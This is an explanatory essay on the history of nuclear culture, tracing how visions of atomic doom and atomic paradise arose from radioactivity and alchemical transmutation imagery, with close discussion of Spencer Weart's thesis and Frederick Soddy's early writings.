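# Transmutation imagery in visions of atomic doom and atomic paradise

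## What were the atomic doom and the atomic paradise?

Atomic doom and atomic paradise are two visions of the future that developed around nuclear science between the 1890s and the 1960s. In one, atomic energy ends civilisation or all life on Earth, and in the other it ends want, disease, toil and war. Scientists, journalists and heads of government voiced both visions, and the same person often did so within a few paragraphs. Historians of nuclear culture (the images, stories and attitudes that surround nuclear science) have long tried to explain why people expected such opposite things from one technology.

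The visions of atomic doom and atomic paradise came into full public view in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. In *The Nuclear Age in Popular Media*, a comparison of illustrated magazines in eight countries, the historian Dick van Lente (2012) describes the "two diametrically opposed visions" that soon followed. Many commentators assumed that other nations would build the bomb and that the next world war might kill everyone. They also expected cheap nuclear power to drive family cars and interplanetary rockets, nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals, and deserts to become farmland.

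### Two kinds of prediction

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing his first article about the bomb when he heard the news from Nagasaki. The text, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has edited from his manuscript, describes a doom that would end civilisation but not the human species. Russell expected a war with atomic bombs on both sides to wipe out every large city, laboratory and centre of government. The survivors would live in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, and would probably lack the skill to make another bomb.

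Ten years later, the hydrogen bomb had made the forecast worse. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the founding text of the Pugwash movement of scientists for disarmament, Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that engineers could now build a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive dust and rain from many such bombs, they wrote, might kill everyone, a minority suddenly and the rest by slow disease. No expert they knew of called this outcome certain, but none could rule it out.

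The most quoted vision of atomic paradise came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in a 1954 speech to science writers. Strauss expected the next generation to have electricity "too cheap to meter", to know of great famines only from history, to travel fast with almost no danger, and to live far longer. Defenders of the nuclear industry later argued that he had meant fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, which his commission was then researching in secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), disputes this in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He reports that Strauss's papers contain no evidence that he meant fusion, that the speech dealt with fission, and that Strauss repeated the forecast days later when radio reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", the reactors of the day. Electricity companies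 were unimpressed, and the head of one Cleveland utility called the idea a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill.

Other writers put the two futures side by side. *Atomic and Human Energy*, an editorial in The New Republic of 27 August 1945, described a fear that some later weapon might destroy the whole human race, but also suggested that mastery of the same power might abolish material want "for all men and for all time". The editors doubted that promise because electricity was already a small share of most industrial costs, and because the advanced countries had known before the war how to produce enough to end poverty but had failed to distribute it. President Harry Truman put danger and promise into one sentence of his message to Congress of 3 October 1945, now in the Truman Library. That month, *Popular Mechanics* ran an article with the double title "Atomic Bomb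 for War / Atomic Bomb for Peace". As the bookseller J. F. Ptak notes, half of its illustration showed military uses and half peaceful ones.

The pairing of atomic doom with atomic paradise is older than Hiroshima. Winston Churchill, then out of government, published the essay *Fifty Years Hence* in December 1931, seven years before anyone knew of fission. In the text reproduced by Teaching American History, he wrote that nuclear energy was at least a million times more powerful than the energy of coal. With it, people could grow food in cellars without sunlight, turn ploughed fields into parks and give every home a garden. He also wrote that a year's rain on the Epsom racecourse would hold enough energy to melt the ice at both poles, which he seems to have considered a benefit. Later in the essay he warned that explosives, energy and machinery would soon exist on a scale that could "annihilate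 whole nations", and he asked whether the world itself might be wrecked.

Some of the best-known pairings of doom and paradise fit the definitions used here less well than they seem to, because both terms refer to what people expected from atomic energy. The manifesto of 1955 ends with a choice between "a new Paradise" and universal death, but its signatories expected that paradise to come from giving up war, not from reactors. Similarly, in his article of 1945, Russell credited science in general, rather than the atom, with the power to lighten labour and abolish poverty. Such texts show that people used images of heaven and hell when they wrote about the bomb, but they are weaker evidence that anyone expected both from atomic energy.

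### Radioactivity, decay and fission

An atom has a small, dense nucleus of protons and neutrons with electrons around it. The number of protons determines the element, with 82 for lead and 92 for uranium. Most nuclei are stable, but a radioactive nucleus eventually emits a particle and releases energy. The French physicist Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in uranium in 1896, and for several years nobody knew where the energy came from.

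Ernest Rutherford, a physicist from New Zealand, and Frederick Soddy, an English chemist, worked together at McGill University in Montreal in 1901 and 1902. *The Cause and Nature of Radioactivity, Part I* (Rutherford and Soddy, 1902) describes how they dissolved a salt of the radioactive metal thorium and used ammonia to bring the thorium back out as a solid. The remaining liquid contained no thorium, yet it left a residue hundreds of times more radioactive, weight for weight, than ordinary thorium oxide. They named the unknown substance in it thorium X and put both samples aside over the Christmas vacation. About three weeks later, the thorium, which had fallen to some 36 per cent of its normal activity, had recovered almost completely, while the thorium X had lost nearly all of its activity. Regular measurements on fresh samples showed that the thorium regained half of its lost activity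 in about four days, the same time the thorium X took to lose half of its own. Thorium was continually producing a new kind of matter, whose radioactivity then faded.

Soddy later offered an everyday comparison in Scientific American's *What is a Chemical Element?*: a chemist removes all the silver from a piece of lead, then finds silver in it again, time after time. One element was turning into another, a change called transmutation. Alchemists had sought it for centuries, and in their tradition the word also covered the purification of matter and of the person who worked on it. The two men knew the word would sound like alchemy, and according to the science site OpenMind, they preferred "transformation" in print.

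This kind of radioactive decay happens at a fixed rate, which physicists measure by the half-life, the time in which half the atoms in a sample break up. The half-life of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, is about 4.5 billion years, and neither Rutherford nor Soddy could find any way to shorten it.

The German chemist Otto Hahn carried out the decisive experiments on nuclear fission in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that a neutron had entered a uranium nucleus and split it into two roughly equal parts. The split also frees two or three more neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. If two from every fission do so, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and about eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes around a millionth of a second. A power station uses the same reaction,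 but control rods in its reactor absorb the surplus neutrons, so that on average one neutron from each fission causes another and the heat comes out steadily.

### How much energy?

The energy figures that excited people before 1938 were for radioactive decay. *Experimental Aspects of Geoneutrino Detection* (Smirnov, 2019), a review of the physics behind the Earth's internal heat, gives 51.77 million electronvolts (MeV) as the energy that one atom of uranium-238 releases as it decays to stable lead. One MeV is 1.602 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Along the way, the atom emits eight alpha particles, which carry away two protons each, and six electrons, each of which leaves behind one extra proton. This takes it from uranium's 92 protons to 92 − 16 + 6 = 82, the number for lead.

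- Energy per atom: 51.77 × 1.602 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻¹² joules
- Atoms in a kilogram: (1,000 ÷ 238) × 6.022 × 10²³ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴
- Energy per kilogram of uranium: ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ joules
- Energy per kilogram of good coal when it burns: ≈ 3 × 10⁷ joules
- Ratio: ≈ 700,000

Particles called antineutrinos carry off about 8 per cent of the uranium's energy, which lowers the usable ratio to roughly 640,000. Soddy (1912), in *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, equated one ton of uranium or thorium with a million tons of coal. That is very close for a calculation made before anyone had a settled picture of the nucleus. His 1909 estimate had been about three times too high.

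The ratio leaves out time. On Smirnov's figures, a kilogram of natural uranium gives off heat at about 98 millionths of a watt, so it needs some ten thousand years to release as much heat as a kilogram of coal gives in a fire. Soddy (1909), in *The Interpretation of Radium*, told readers that a one-pound bottle of uranium oxide held the energy of hundreds of tons of coal but was "practically valueless" as a source of power, because nobody could speed up the decay. Churchill made the same point in 1931 when he wrote that the match to light the bonfire was still missing.

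Fission made it possible to release the atom's energy, though not by changing the rate of radioactive decay, as Soddy had hoped. It splits the nucleus, which releases roughly 200 MeV per atom, about four times the yield of the whole decay chain. The early enthusiasts were right about how much energy the atom held, but they had no way of knowing whether anyone would ever be able to release it.

### Chronology

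| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1896 | Becquerel discovers radioactivity in uranium. |
| 1901–02 | Rutherford and Soddy find that radioactive atoms turn into other elements. |
| 1938 | Hahn's experiments in December give the first clear evidence of fission. |
| 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. |
| 1952 | The United States explodes the first full-scale hydrogen device. |
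| 1953 | President Dwight Eisenhower proposes international work on peaceful uses in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations. |
| 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. |

From 1902 to 1938, people knew that atoms held enormous energy but had no way to release it. Anything they wrote then about atomic ruin or atomic plenty was a guess and could not have been a response to Hiroshima. By about 1965, the end of the period van Lente studies, people had more or less grown used to the atomic age, and public discussion was moving to other subjects.

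### One source or several?

If a kilogram of metal holds as much energy as 700 tonnes of coal, anyone can picture it destroying a city or powering one, without help from older stories. But the amount of energy doesn't explain why forecasts of the atomic paradise regularly included slower ageing and reconciliation between nations. Spencer Weart, the historian whose 1988 book on nuclear fear did much to shape the subject, argues that both visions descend from transmutation, an image far older than nuclear technology, in which a hidden power destroys the world and remakes it.

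Other explanations give the two visions separate origins. Fear of the bomb may have come first, with hope following as a comfort, or governments and companies may have created the hope to sell reactors. These explanations are not mutually exclusive. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, a study of American nuclear policy, traces the contradictions of both the military and the civilian atom to "their excessive power", but also argues that talk of the peaceful atom dulled people's fear of the military one. Writing from before 1938 is the place to start in asking whether doom and paradise came from one source or several, because its authors had no bomb to fear or reactor to promote.

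## How could one image produce both a ruined world and a perfect one?

Spencer Weart, a physicist turned historian, directed the Center for History of Physics at the American Institute of Physics. When he studied the mid-century nuclear debates, he kept finding images he recognised, such as a cartoon of the Earth as a round bomb on a fuse. Writers at the start of the twentieth century had described exploding planets in much the same way, long before anyone split a uranium nucleus. In *Images of nuclear energy*, an article for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Weart (1991) concluded that the emotions came before the devices.

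His full argument is in two books, *Nuclear Fear* (1988) and a shorter revision, *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012). He argues that alchemists left behind a picture of matter that dies and rises again in a purer form. By the early twentieth century, popular culture also had a stock of marvellous cities, wrecked planets, magic rays and monsters. People read these images into radioactivity because they knew so little about it, and the word "transmutation" encouraged them to. They later understood real bombs and reactors through the same images.

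### Death and rebirth in the crucible

Alchemists described their main work as a sequence of colours. They first cooked the ingredients down to a uniform black mass, a stage they called *nigredo* and thought of as death and rotting. Next came a whitening, *albedo*, which stood for purification, and then a yellowing, *citrinitas*, which some authors left out. The last stage was a reddening, *rubedo*, the sign that the philosophers' stone was ready. Alchemists believed the stone would turn base metals such as lead into gold and yield the elixir of life, which would cure disease and restore youth.

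Matter had to rot in the black stage before it could become gold, so anyone who pictured transmutation pictured destruction followed by perfection. Weart finds the same order on larger scales. A person sinks into spiritual darkness before a great inner change, and a society goes through plague and war before it reaches a Golden Age, a name he considers no coincidence. On the largest scale, fire consumes the whole universe and a purified world follows, as the millennium follows Armageddon in Christian prophecy.

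If people did have this pattern in mind, it would explain the parts of the atomic paradise that the energy figures don't explain. The elixir would explain why forecasters expected atomic science to slow ageing, and the purified alchemist why they expected it to make people wiser and more peaceful.

Historians of alchemy disagree about whether alchemists cared much for inner change. The psychologist Carl Jung read their texts as projections of the unconscious mind, and Mircea Eliade, a historian of religion, treated their work as a kind of religious practice. Călian's *Alkimia Operativa and Alkimia Speculativa* (2010) reviews an attack on both readings by the historians of science William Newman and Lawrence Principe. They argue that alchemists were mainly laboratory workers, that much of their strange language can be decoded as chemistry, and that nobody in the seventeenth century treated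 alchemy and chemistry as separate subjects. In their view, the idea of an inner alchemy that transforms the soul fully developed only among nineteenth-century occultists such as Mary Anne Atwood and Arthur Edward Waite. Călian thinks treating alchemy only as early science is too narrow, but he reports that scholars of alchemy have accepted Newman and Principe's case almost without reservation.

Their criticism does not undermine the double promise. According to an account of Principe's work in the magazine Distillations, alchemists tried to transmute metals and also made medicines, so gold and healing were both practical goals. There is weaker evidence that the purified soul and the purified society were medieval ideas. Weart's argument can still hold, because it depends on what educated people around 1900 believed alchemy had been. But the occultists' version was then quite new, so part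 of the "archaic" image may have been little more than two generations older than Soddy.

### Four images from before fission

Weart devotes the first four chapters of the 2012 book to images that circulated before 1938. The White City takes its name from the fairgrounds of the 1893 Chicago exposition, where visitors walked along broad avenues with fountains and saw steel dynamos beside alabaster sculptures under the new electric lamps. The French chemist Marcellin Berthelot wrote that by the year 2000 the whole Earth would be a garden and people would be kinder and happier, partly because scientists would have found a limitless source of energy. Neither the fair nor Berthelot's prediction drew on radioactivity. By 1934, Waldemar Kaempffert, science editor of the New York Times, had included atomic energy in such predictions. He expected one building no larger than a small-town post office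 to hold the equipment for the entire country's atomic energy, and he thought gold might become a by-product cheap enough for roofing.

The second image is the destroyed planet. In most older stories about the end of the world, God or a cosmic accident brought it about. In journalism and science fiction after 1901, Weart finds a newer idea, that a single careless person could do it. Rutherford spoke of "some fool in a laboratory" who might blow up the universe without meaning to. But Crease (2010), in *Nuclear fear revisited*, summarises Weart's finding that stories of nuclear disaster closely resemble earlier ones about magicians and alchemists, who also probe nature's secrets with special devices and release powers they can't control.

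Since antiquity, myths had credited rays with the power both to give life and to kill. Weart reports that scientists who studied X-rays received letters from people who thought it wrong to investigate "death rays". By 1930, Americans and others could buy about a hundred patent medicines with radium as the active ingredient, which the makers recommended for ailments from warts to baldness. In the film *The Invisible Ray* (1936), Boris Karloff plays a scientist whose radium projector can cure people or blast them. After receiving a dose of his own radiation, he starts to glow in the dark, goes mad and kills people by touching them.

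The last of the four is the monstrous creature, which may serve its maker or turn on him. Grinchpun (2015), in a review of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, lists its ancestors as the golem of Jewish legend, Frankenstein's monster and the robots of the play *R.U.R.*

The ray and the creature each contain both a hope and a fear, but it takes a story to connect the White City with the destroyed planet. Weart opens the 2012 book with one he put together from many familiar stories. A scientist who has studied alchemy finds out how to release the energy in atoms, and imagines white towers among gardens. He builds a ray projector that cures some people and gives others cancer. Because enemies threaten his country, he also builds an armed robot in an underground laboratory. One day he proposes to try a ray on the woman who might have been his lover. It might make her immortal, but she runs away. He loses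 his mind, climbs inside the robot and rides it to the surface, where the authorities attack and set off its weapons. Radioactive poison kills everything on the planet.

Ruin turns into renewal when the woman comes out of her shelter and tries to lift the burnt robot. It cracks open like a shell, and the man crawls out sane. He and the woman join hands, and a wiser human race will descend from them, perhaps with a white city after all. The blackened robot plays the same role as the black mass in the crucible, because the purified man can come out only after everything has burned.

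The story shows that the four images fit together, but not how often people had combined them. Weart acknowledges that it is a composite, and only the opening, which follows Soddy's life, is historical fact. His summary of *The Invisible Ray*, for instance, includes a healing ray, a mad scientist and a series of murders, but no better world at the end. Gail Russell, who reviewed the first book in The Christian Science Monitor's *Images that shape the nuclear debate* (1988), thought the composite story matched the public debate on nuclear energy "except for the happy ending". That exception matters because the story needs the happy ending to be about transmutation rather than just disaster.

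### The canals of Mars

Weart begins his explanation of how such images became attached to atoms with Mars. In the late nineteenth century, a few astronomers thought they could see thin lines across its blurred disc. Camille Flammarion, a French populariser of astronomy, said in 1892 that these were probably canals built by an older race. Percival Lowell of Boston went further, arguing that Mars was at a later stage of evolution than the Earth and had dried out with age, so people could see their own future in it. He concluded that the Martians must have outgrown war, because the canals crossed the whole planet. Most professional astronomers scoffed, but much of the public half believed it.

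Flammarion and Lowell saw canals on Mars that did not exist. They already had an idea of what an advanced civilisation would look like, and their view of the planet was too blurred to rule it out. Weart calls this projection and considers it central to any history of images. He believes the same thing happened with radioactivity after 1901. When Soddy compared humanity's future with atomic energy to a dragonfly's life after it leaves the water, he was, in Weart's view, describing hopes he had held before he worked on thorium.

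The comparison with Mars works better for some of these hopes than for others. Unlike Lowell's canals, the energy in uranium was real, so projection isn't needed to explain why Soddy expected ships and cities to run on atoms. But it might explain why he and others also expected people to become healthier and better.

Weart also gives more ordinary reasons for the excitement. Experts were warning that coal would run out. Electric trams and street lamps had transformed cities within Soddy's lifetime, so it was reasonable to expect a new source of energy to transform them again. Scientists wanted money for their laboratories and students for their classes, and newspapers wanted sensational stories. All of this would have produced a good deal of atomic optimism even if nobody had heard of the philosophers' stone.

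### Why the word mattered

According to Weart, archaic images entered stories about nuclear energy through the concept of transmutation. When Soddy first used the word in the laboratory, Rutherford told him to stop, or people would "have our heads off as alchemists". The press was soon writing about "the new alchemists", and by the 1930s even Rutherford titled a popular book on atomic physics *The Newer Alchemy*. Weart notes that Soddy, who had read up on the history of alchemy, reminded his audience that the philosophers' stone was also supposed to be the elixir of life. Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting that radium might cure all cancer, make the blind see and even raise the dead.

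It's difficult to tell how much of this was due to the word "transmutation". Soddy used it late in 1901, and he and Rutherford worked out during 1902 how much energy was involved. Soddy didn't explain the discovery to magazine readers until May 1903, so the public learned of transmutation and its energy at the same time. A better test would compare authors who used the language of alchemy with authors who wrote only about energy. If Weart is right, the first group should have promised rebirth and long life more often and also written more about the end of the world.

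### From images to bombs and reactors

Finally, Weart argues that the public thought much the same about nuclear energy after Hiroshima as it had since the turn of the century. Some of his best evidence is that in August 1945 broadcasters were talking of doomsday, hellfire and Frankenstein before any accurate report had arrived from Hiroshima. They knew almost nothing about what the bomb had done, so they must have taken their comparisons from somewhere else.

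Weart sees the same process in attitudes to reactors. In 1989 the atomic energy authorities in Taiwan ran an elaborate campaign to win support for a new reactor, and surveys showed that if it had any effect, it made people more worried. Weart thinks this happened because even a reassuring reminder of nuclear power calls up the frightening images. But people may have distrusted an expensive official campaign. In an interview for Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, Weart himself said that a lack of trust in the authorities underlies much nuclear anxiety.

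In both books, Weart describes nuclear energy as a "modern arcanum". *Arcanum* is Latin for a secret, and alchemists used the word for their hidden knowledge. Weart means that nuclear energy has become a symbol for a whole set of ideas. Kirkus Reviews' *Nuclear Fear* (1988) quotes the first book's definition, which covers every theme of "personal, social and cosmic destruction and rebirth". A person who hears about a reactor may therefore also think of mad scientists, mutants and the end of the world, even if the news is about electricity prices.

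In the first book's history, according to Kirkus Reviews, hopeful and fearful images balanced each other until the 1950s, but between 1956 and 1986 the balance broke down and people came to distrust the whole technology. Weart blames fallout, the radioactive dust from bomb tests, which became a public issue in the mid-1950s. His explanation is plausible, but it is awkward for the one-image thesis. An alchemist could not keep the black stage and leave out the gold, because the black stage existed for the sake of the gold. If the public dropped the hope and kept the fear within about twenty years, the two were not so tightly connected.

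In the 2012 edition, Weart also tries to explain how images affect people. The first book drew on Jung, among others, but Weart told Matthews that for the revision he could use newer work in neuroscience and social science on how anxieties arise, spread and influence behaviour. He thought this work deepened his earlier analysis without overturning it. Gordin (2012), in a review of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, likewise writes that the book cites recent findings from cognitive psychology to support its interpretations, but that its overall direction hasn't changed. In Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012), David Ropeik, who writes about risk, took the book's main lesson to be that feeling and instinct guide people's sense of danger.

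If people learn to associate radiation with monsters from films and comics, Weart doesn't need a collective unconscious to explain how the images pass from one generation to the next. But research on people alive today can't show what newspaper readers in 1903 felt when they saw the word "transmutation".

### How much does the thesis claim?

Weart's argument combines three claims, and a reader can accept the weaker ones without the stronger. The most modest is that the images are older than nuclear technology. Supporting it requires dated examples from before fission, preferably from before 1896, and Weart has many, including the Chicago fair and Flammarion's canals. Gordin, who disagrees with him on other matters, accepts that people had made the familiar associations long before the first bomb test in July 1945.

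A stronger claim is that atomic doom and atomic paradise belong to one structure. Supporting it would take many texts in which the ruin leads to the paradise. Finding both in the same magazine or essay isn't enough, because an author can list the dangers and benefits of anything. Supporting the claim would also require comparing nuclear energy with other inventions. Weart writes that the old myths gathered around nuclear energy "far more than" around any other technological development, which he could only show by looking just as hard at electricity, aircraft or poison gas.

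Some of his own findings point the other way. He says that until the end of the 1930s the anxieties were largely confined to science fiction, while journalists were mostly hopeful. He also studied American magazine headlines about radiation from 1900 to 1940 and found, according to Scientific American, that three-quarters were neutral or evenly divided between good and bad news. So hope and fear often appeared in different kinds of writing, for different readers, and much of the ordinary coverage was not visionary.

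Christianity is another difficulty because, as Grinchpun points out, it is a second source of nuclear imagery in Weart's account, alongside alchemy. Anyone who had heard the Book of Revelation read in church could know a story in which terrible destruction comes before a perfect world without any knowledge of alchemy. Weart responds by treating Armageddon and the millennium as further cases of transmutation. This makes his thesis broader but harder to test, since almost any story in which things get worse and then better would support it.

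The strongest claim is that these images influenced what governments and companies did. Grinchpun quotes the preface of Weart's 2012 book, which gives as its central argument that images buried in people's minds have affected history more than is commonly thought. Proving such influence would require records of particular decisions, showing that the people in charge were thinking in these terms and would have chosen differently based on money, strategy and engineering alone.

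Weart argues that the civilian reactor programme began long before normal business practice would have justified it, because traditional imagery encouraged officials and scientists to promise too much. He also says that Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s plan to shoot down missiles from space, grew out of death-ray stories. Reagan had played an agent who guards the secret of an atomic ray cannon in the film *Murder in the Air* (1940). Crease says that in the Bush administration's campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, warnings about nuclear weapons were more effective than warnings about biological or chemical ones.

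The reactor programme is the most promising of these cases because business reasons don't seem to explain it, though governments also had military and diplomatic reasons. The film proves that Reagan had come across the idea of a defensive ray, but not that he remembered it when he approved the budget forty years later. In the Iraq case, officials used an existing fear to win support, which is different from being led by that fear to invade.

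Wellerstein (2016), in *The psychological power of nuclear weapons*, draws a more limited idea from Weart's work. He explains that people use nuclear images to advance their own aims and then lose control of the images. American leaders who wanted support for new weapons could encourage fear of Soviet bombs, but the same fear persuaded many citizens that civil defence was pointless. On this account, images can change the outcome of a policy even when they had no part in the original decision. The historian Allan Winkler, in AIP's *Nuclear Fear* (1989), quotes Weart's own qualification that the effects of imagery "were strongest where they joined with the laws of physics".

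Gordin objects that Weart pays too little attention to the material connections between bombs and reactors. Reactors produce the plutonium for warheads, and the uranium for reactors and bombs comes from the same mines. Early nuclear engines drove submarines, some of which carried nuclear missiles, and the Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors and manufactured weapons. A citizen who connected the power station with the bomb may therefore have been thinking clearly. Gordin would still put Weart's arguments at the centre of any future history, but would add the political history of nuclear production.

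### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers admired the books. Winkler called the first one superb and a landmark study, though he was writing for the magazine of Weart's own institute. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, considers it the most comprehensive and ambitious history of nuclear hopes and fears, and says that Weart takes more risks with psychology than historians usually do.

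Not everyone was convinced by Weart's use of psychology. In its review of *Nuclear Fear* (1988), Publishers Weekly remarked that he "dabbles in psychology". Grinchpun finds some of the explanations forced, especially the idea that protesters concentrated on fallout and reactors because they had displaced their fear of nuclear war. He doubts that displacement, a theory about individual minds, can explain the behaviour of a whole movement.

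Russell instead complained in The Christian Science Monitor that Weart told readers a great deal about the images that opponents of nuclear power used and very little about their arguments. Two years after the Chernobyl accident, she thought some of those arguments deserved an answer. She cited the proposed waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which had three earthquake faults and, in her view, was chosen partly because the state had a small delegation in Congress.

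Weart openly supports nuclear power as a way to limit climate change. This may be why he and his reviewers spend so much more time on fear than on hope, although his theory is about both. He accepts, however, that facts can change images as well as the other way round. The astronomer Jay Pasachoff quotes a line from the personal note at the end of the 2012 book: "The best way to affect imagery is to alter reality."

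## Did the first writers on radioactivity imagine paradise and ruin together?

Frederick Soddy was thinking about alchemy before he had seen any element change. Chemistry World's *The now-forgotten transmutation controversy* dates his exchange with Rutherford over the word "transmutation" to 1900, while OpenMind's *Rutherford and Soddy, the True Alchemists* (2021) dates it to 1901. The later date must be right, because the two men only started working together in October 1901. The words come from Soddy, whose biographer Muriel Howorth published the story half a century later. Rutherford worried about ridicule, but according to Scientific American's *How the "Newer Alchemy" was Received*, the theory met surprisingly little opposition.

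A year earlier, Soddy had dismissed alchemy as "a mental aberration" in the lectures on the history of chemistry that he began at McGill in the autumn of 1900, according to *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove, 1989). During that academic year, he learned from the physicists there that atoms might have parts, and he took seriously the astronomer Norman Lockyer's idea that elements were evolving from one another inside stars. After more historical research, he decided that some alchemists had been honest and able chemists, and he wrote an unpublished paper, "Alchemy and Chemistry", in which he presented transmutation as the ultimate goal of chemistry.

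Sclove thinks Soddy wrote this paper weeks or months before the thorium experiments, though he admits the evidence is inconclusive. If he is right, alchemy helped Soddy recognise what he had found, and was more than a label that newspapers added afterwards. That would support Spencer Weart's view that the old image shaped the new science. But Sclove also says that Soddy's aim in 1901 was knowledge for its own sake, and that he came to see the consequences for society only over several years. Soddy therefore had the idea of transmutation before he imagined atomic paradise or atomic doom.

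### The storehouse and the lever

The visions followed a 1903 finding by Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde that radium keeps itself slightly warmer than its surroundings. They concluded that it gives out about a million times as much energy as the same weight of any known explosive. Soddy wrote that year that the Earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", and that perhaps only a suitable detonator was needed to return it to chaos. In *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people received the discovery of fission, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens credit him with the first public warning about the dangers of the new science. He was also writing about its benefits. Sclove believes that Soddy's July 1903 article on possible uses of radium was partly an attempt to start an English radium industry, so that scientists could have more radium. Soddy mentioned artificial transmutation only in the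 last paragraph of the article.

Soddy's best-known early remark about atomic doom comes from his 1904 lecture on radium to the Corps of Royal Engineers. He said that nature regulates the output of atomic energy with a lever, and that the man who got his hand on it "would possess a weapon by which he could destroy the earth if he chose". The published versions of the lecture differ slightly. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mystery of the Atom* (2014) and Today in Science History's *Atomic Energy Quotes* agree on this sentence apart from the tense of one verb, but the first describes the energy as an agent in "changing the world's destiny", while the second has "shaping".

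Soddy was speaking to soldiers, and he spoke of levers and weapons. He first expressed his fear in this remark and the one about the storehouse. Neither contains anything alchemical, so they give no evidence that alchemy was its source. A chemist might have said either after comparing radium with dynamite, and neither describes much of a paradise.

### A garden in the distant past

Alchemy features heavily in the last chapter of *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), which Soddy based on free public lectures in Glasgow. He had a practical reason to inspire his audience. He told them in the foreword that research now needed continuous public support, and suggested that the city set up a permanent scientific institution like the Royal Institution in London.

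About halfway through the chapter, Soddy turned to the heat that radium supplies to the Earth. Physicists had believed that the planet was slowly growing too cold for life, but if radioactive rocks were warming it, it might stay much as it was for thousands of millions of years. He then asked how much of the Earth's long past people might have lived through, and offered some "harmless" speculation.

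Soddy started with Ouroboros, the old symbol of a serpent with its tail in its mouth and the motto "The whole is one". It matched his own idea that matter breaks down and gives off energy in one part of the universe while the waste energy builds matter up again elsewhere. He then turned to the old pairing of the philosopher's stone with the elixir of life. He thought this looked like a meaningless jumble but had turned out to be nearly true, because energy is the life of the physical universe and transmutation is the key to that energy. He asked whether the match was a coincidence, but preferred to believe it was an echo of a forgotten civilisation that had mastered the atom, perhaps so long ago that the atoms of its remains had decayed.

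Soddy added that people who could transmute matter would hardly need to work for their bread. Judging by what engineers already did with far less energy, they could transform a desert continent, thaw the poles and make the whole world "one smiling Garden of Eden". They might even emigrate to other planets. Two sentences later he wrote that their rule may have been short. "A single mistake", which he did not describe, would have made Nature the master again and thrown the world back to the beginning of its climb. The biblical Fall of Man, he suggested, might be a memory of this disaster.

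Writers often quote Soddy's Garden of Eden as a forecast of the atomic age. Sclove does so early in his article, but later explains that Soddy was at first "as much looking backwards as ahead" and only afterwards placed the garden firmly in the future. He had done so by the time of his Aberdeen addresses. In *Science and Life*, Soddy (1920) wrote that anyone forecasting life in a world with virtually unlimited energy would have to describe it as "a veritable Garden of Eden".

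Few early texts support the one-image thesis as well as Soddy's. Thirty years before fission, he describes the same power creating a paradise and ruining it in a single paragraph, two or three pages after the emblems of alchemy appear. No atomic bomb existed yet, so he was not offering paradise to comfort people about one.

Soddy's story, however, has the wrong order of events for transmutation. In alchemy, matter blackens before it turns to gold, whereas Soddy's story begins with the garden, and its destruction produces only the need to start again. Soddy himself pointed out that this is the plot of Genesis. Weart could reply that civilisations rising after earlier ones fall also form a pattern of death and rebirth, and the image of the serpent eating its tail supports that reading. But Soddy never suggested that the second civilisation was better because the first had burned, as transmutation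 would require.

Soddy also changed what the alchemical symbols meant. His elixir supplied energy rather than longer life or a purer soul, and he reached the Garden of Eden by asking what engineers could do with more energy. The end of the chapter is entirely about "physical energy", which he thought all living creatures struggle for. He believed people needed decent physical conditions before anyone could expect something higher of them, so he treated moral progress as a possible result of having enough to live on.

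Sclove reports that Soddy revised the chapter in later editions so that the lost race fell "for some unknown reason" instead of through human error. Those editions still described both a paradise and its ruin.

### Why gold stopped mattering

In his 1912 essay on transmutation, Soddy described a different kind of ruin. He argued that the modern world was living on capital. It had inherited a store of energy that had taken geological ages to build up, and was burning through it at an increasing rate. By then Soddy had married the daughter of George Beilby, an industrial chemist who campaigned against the waste of fuel, and Sclove thinks Beilby must have strengthened Soddy's interest in coal.

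Soddy's main example was bread. The chemist William Crookes had warned that the world would run short of wheat, partly because crops need nitrogen compounds and the Chilean deposits that supplied them were limited. Companies responded by using water power and coal to make these compounds from the air. Soddy argued that they had solved the fertiliser shortage by drawing on another store of energy, not by creating anything, and that coal would one day run out like the Chilean nitrate. He called it "pernicious" to assume that some genius would then provide a substitute.

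This explains why he was no longer interested in gold. He assumed that heavy elements contain more internal energy than light ones, so turning silver into gold would take a prohibitive amount of energy, while breaking gold down into silver would release some. A modern alchemist, he wrote, would probably rather turn gold into silver. The metals left over would matter about as little as the waste from a furnace. One side benefit would be new elements made to order, perhaps including a material for aircraft as light as wood and as strong as steel.

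In Soddy's 1912 essay, the catastrophe is that the world never gains access to the atom's energy, which is almost the reverse of atomic doom. Soddy was comparing a future with enough energy to one without it, so a concern with energy supply explains this catastrophe much better than transmutation imagery does.

Other scientists still hoped to make gold. According to Chemistry World, two researchers in Berlin announced in 1924 that they had found gold in the deposits from a mercury lamp. The Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka supported their claim the next year and called it transmutation. Soddy suggested a mechanism, in which a mercury nucleus absorbs an electron. The German chemist Fritz Haber thought he had confirmed the result, until he traced the gold to contamination, in one case from an assistant's spectacles.

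### From a private sun to atomic war

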